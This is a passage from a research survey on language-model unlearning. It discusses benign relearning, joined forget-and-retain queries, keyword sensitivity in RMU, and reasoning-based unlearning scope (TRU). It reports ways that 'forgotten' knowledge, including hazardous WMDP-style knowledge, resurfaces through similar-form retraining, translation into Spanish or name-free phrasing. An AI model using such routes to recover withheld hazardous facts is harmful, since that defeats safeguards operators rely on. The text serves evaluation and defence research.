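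Training on questions similar in form to the forgotten ones can also undo forgetting. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), models unlearned ten of TOFU's invented authors and were then trained on either other questions about those authors or questions of the same form about different ones. The paper reports that similar form brings back the forgotten answers more than shared topic does. Its remedy is to rephrase the forget queries in varied forms before unlearning. Correctly answered boundary queries could also bring back forgotten answers, which is a reason to keep forget queries in the training mix alongside them, as RULE does.

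### Two questions in one message

A user might ask about King and Rowling in the same message. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) tests such cases by joining forget queries to retained questions from TOFU, RWKU, a set about Harry Potter and a set about hazardous science. One example asks what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised and then what Iorek Byrnison's kingdom is called in *His Dark Materials*.

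They compared each reply with the original model's answer to the retained question alone. When the forget query came first, overlap on RWKU fell from 0.249 to 0.092 for gradient ascent and from 0.191 to 0.053 for NPO. On Harry Potter, it fell from 0.311 to 0.142 for gradient ascent and from 0.302 to 0.151 for NPO. These drops are large, but unlearning may not explain all of them. The original model might also answer the retained question differently when it is joined to another, and the paper gives no overlap score for that case.

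A second test replaces a wrong option in general-subject multiple-choice questions with a term from the forget set, such as the name of a viral enzyme in an algebra question. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0 to 49.7 percent, while the other methods changed by less than 2 points. This agrees with SUITE's finding that RMU reacts to words.

RULE's reward would also work poorly on joined questions. The best reply refuses the half about King and answers the half about Rowling, but RULE's pattern searches the whole reply for refusal phrases, so it would classify that reply as a refusal. If the question were scored as a boundary query, the reply could earn at most 0.5. Adding joined questions to training would therefore require a reward that scores each half separately.

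JensUn++ may handle these cases better because some of its training examples put a forget query and its refusal before a retained question, so the model is trained to answer right after a refusal. Peleg and colleagues don't report scores on joined questions.

Some questions have no obvious right response. Hu and colleagues ask whether a model that has unlearned bioweapons should answer whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is a medicine made from botulinum toxin, which is also a potential weapon. More training examples won't settle this until the operator decides whether the model should answer the question.

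### Reasoning about the scope

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, try to make that decision explicit. They define the unlearning scope of a text as every other text that expresses the same knowledge for the purposes of the task, including paraphrases and translations. In their case studies, earlier methods missed this scope. After NPO training, a model produced gibberish when asked a biology question it should have forgotten, but revealed the answer when asked in Spanish. Gradient ascent with a retain loss damaged answers both inside and outside the scope.

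Their method, targeted reasoning unlearning (TRU), has a strong reasoning model write a chain of reasoning and a suitable response for each example in the forget set. Supervised training then teaches the smaller model to reproduce both, while a second loss based on gradient ascent makes the original answer less likely. A model trained this way might reason that the Pennywise question is in scope because Pennywise comes from *It*, which King wrote, a connection that name matching can't make.

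Liao and colleagues report that TRU beat the other methods on both forgetting and retention on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. This is encouraging, but weaker evidence about nearby questions. Their formal definition requires good performance only on data like the retain set, which they assume shares no knowledge with the forget set. A question about the film of *The Shining* is partly related to a forget query without being a paraphrase of one, so the definition doesn't cover how the model should respond.

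Reasoning about scope also requires some of the knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove. To recognize that the Pennywise question is about King, the model must retain the fact that King created the clown. If users can read the reasoning, they may find that fact there. If the gradient-ascent loss erased it, the model could no longer recognize that the question is about King. The approach therefore suits an operator who wants the model to withhold facts better than one who must erase them.

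### What remains untested for RULE

Chang and Lee, Hu and colleagues, and Peleg and colleagues did not test RULE, ReRULE or ASRU in their experiments. The closest evidence comes from RWKU, where RULE kept 84 percent of the original overlap on neighbour questions. That would be surprisingly high if the model had lost everything at tier 0, but RWKU averages closer and more distant neighbours together. RWKU's adversarial prompts also mix several techniques, so RULE's score on them doesn't show how often the model reveals facts when the question leaves out the name.

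Researchers could first test for name matching without new training by using RULE's existing RWKU answers. They would sort the neighbour questions by whether they contain the target's name or the title of a work, then compare the refusal rates. A much higher rate on questions with the name would be strong evidence of the shortcut. Testing the Pennywise problem would require new questions, because each must identify the target without naming it and ask for a fact the original model knew.
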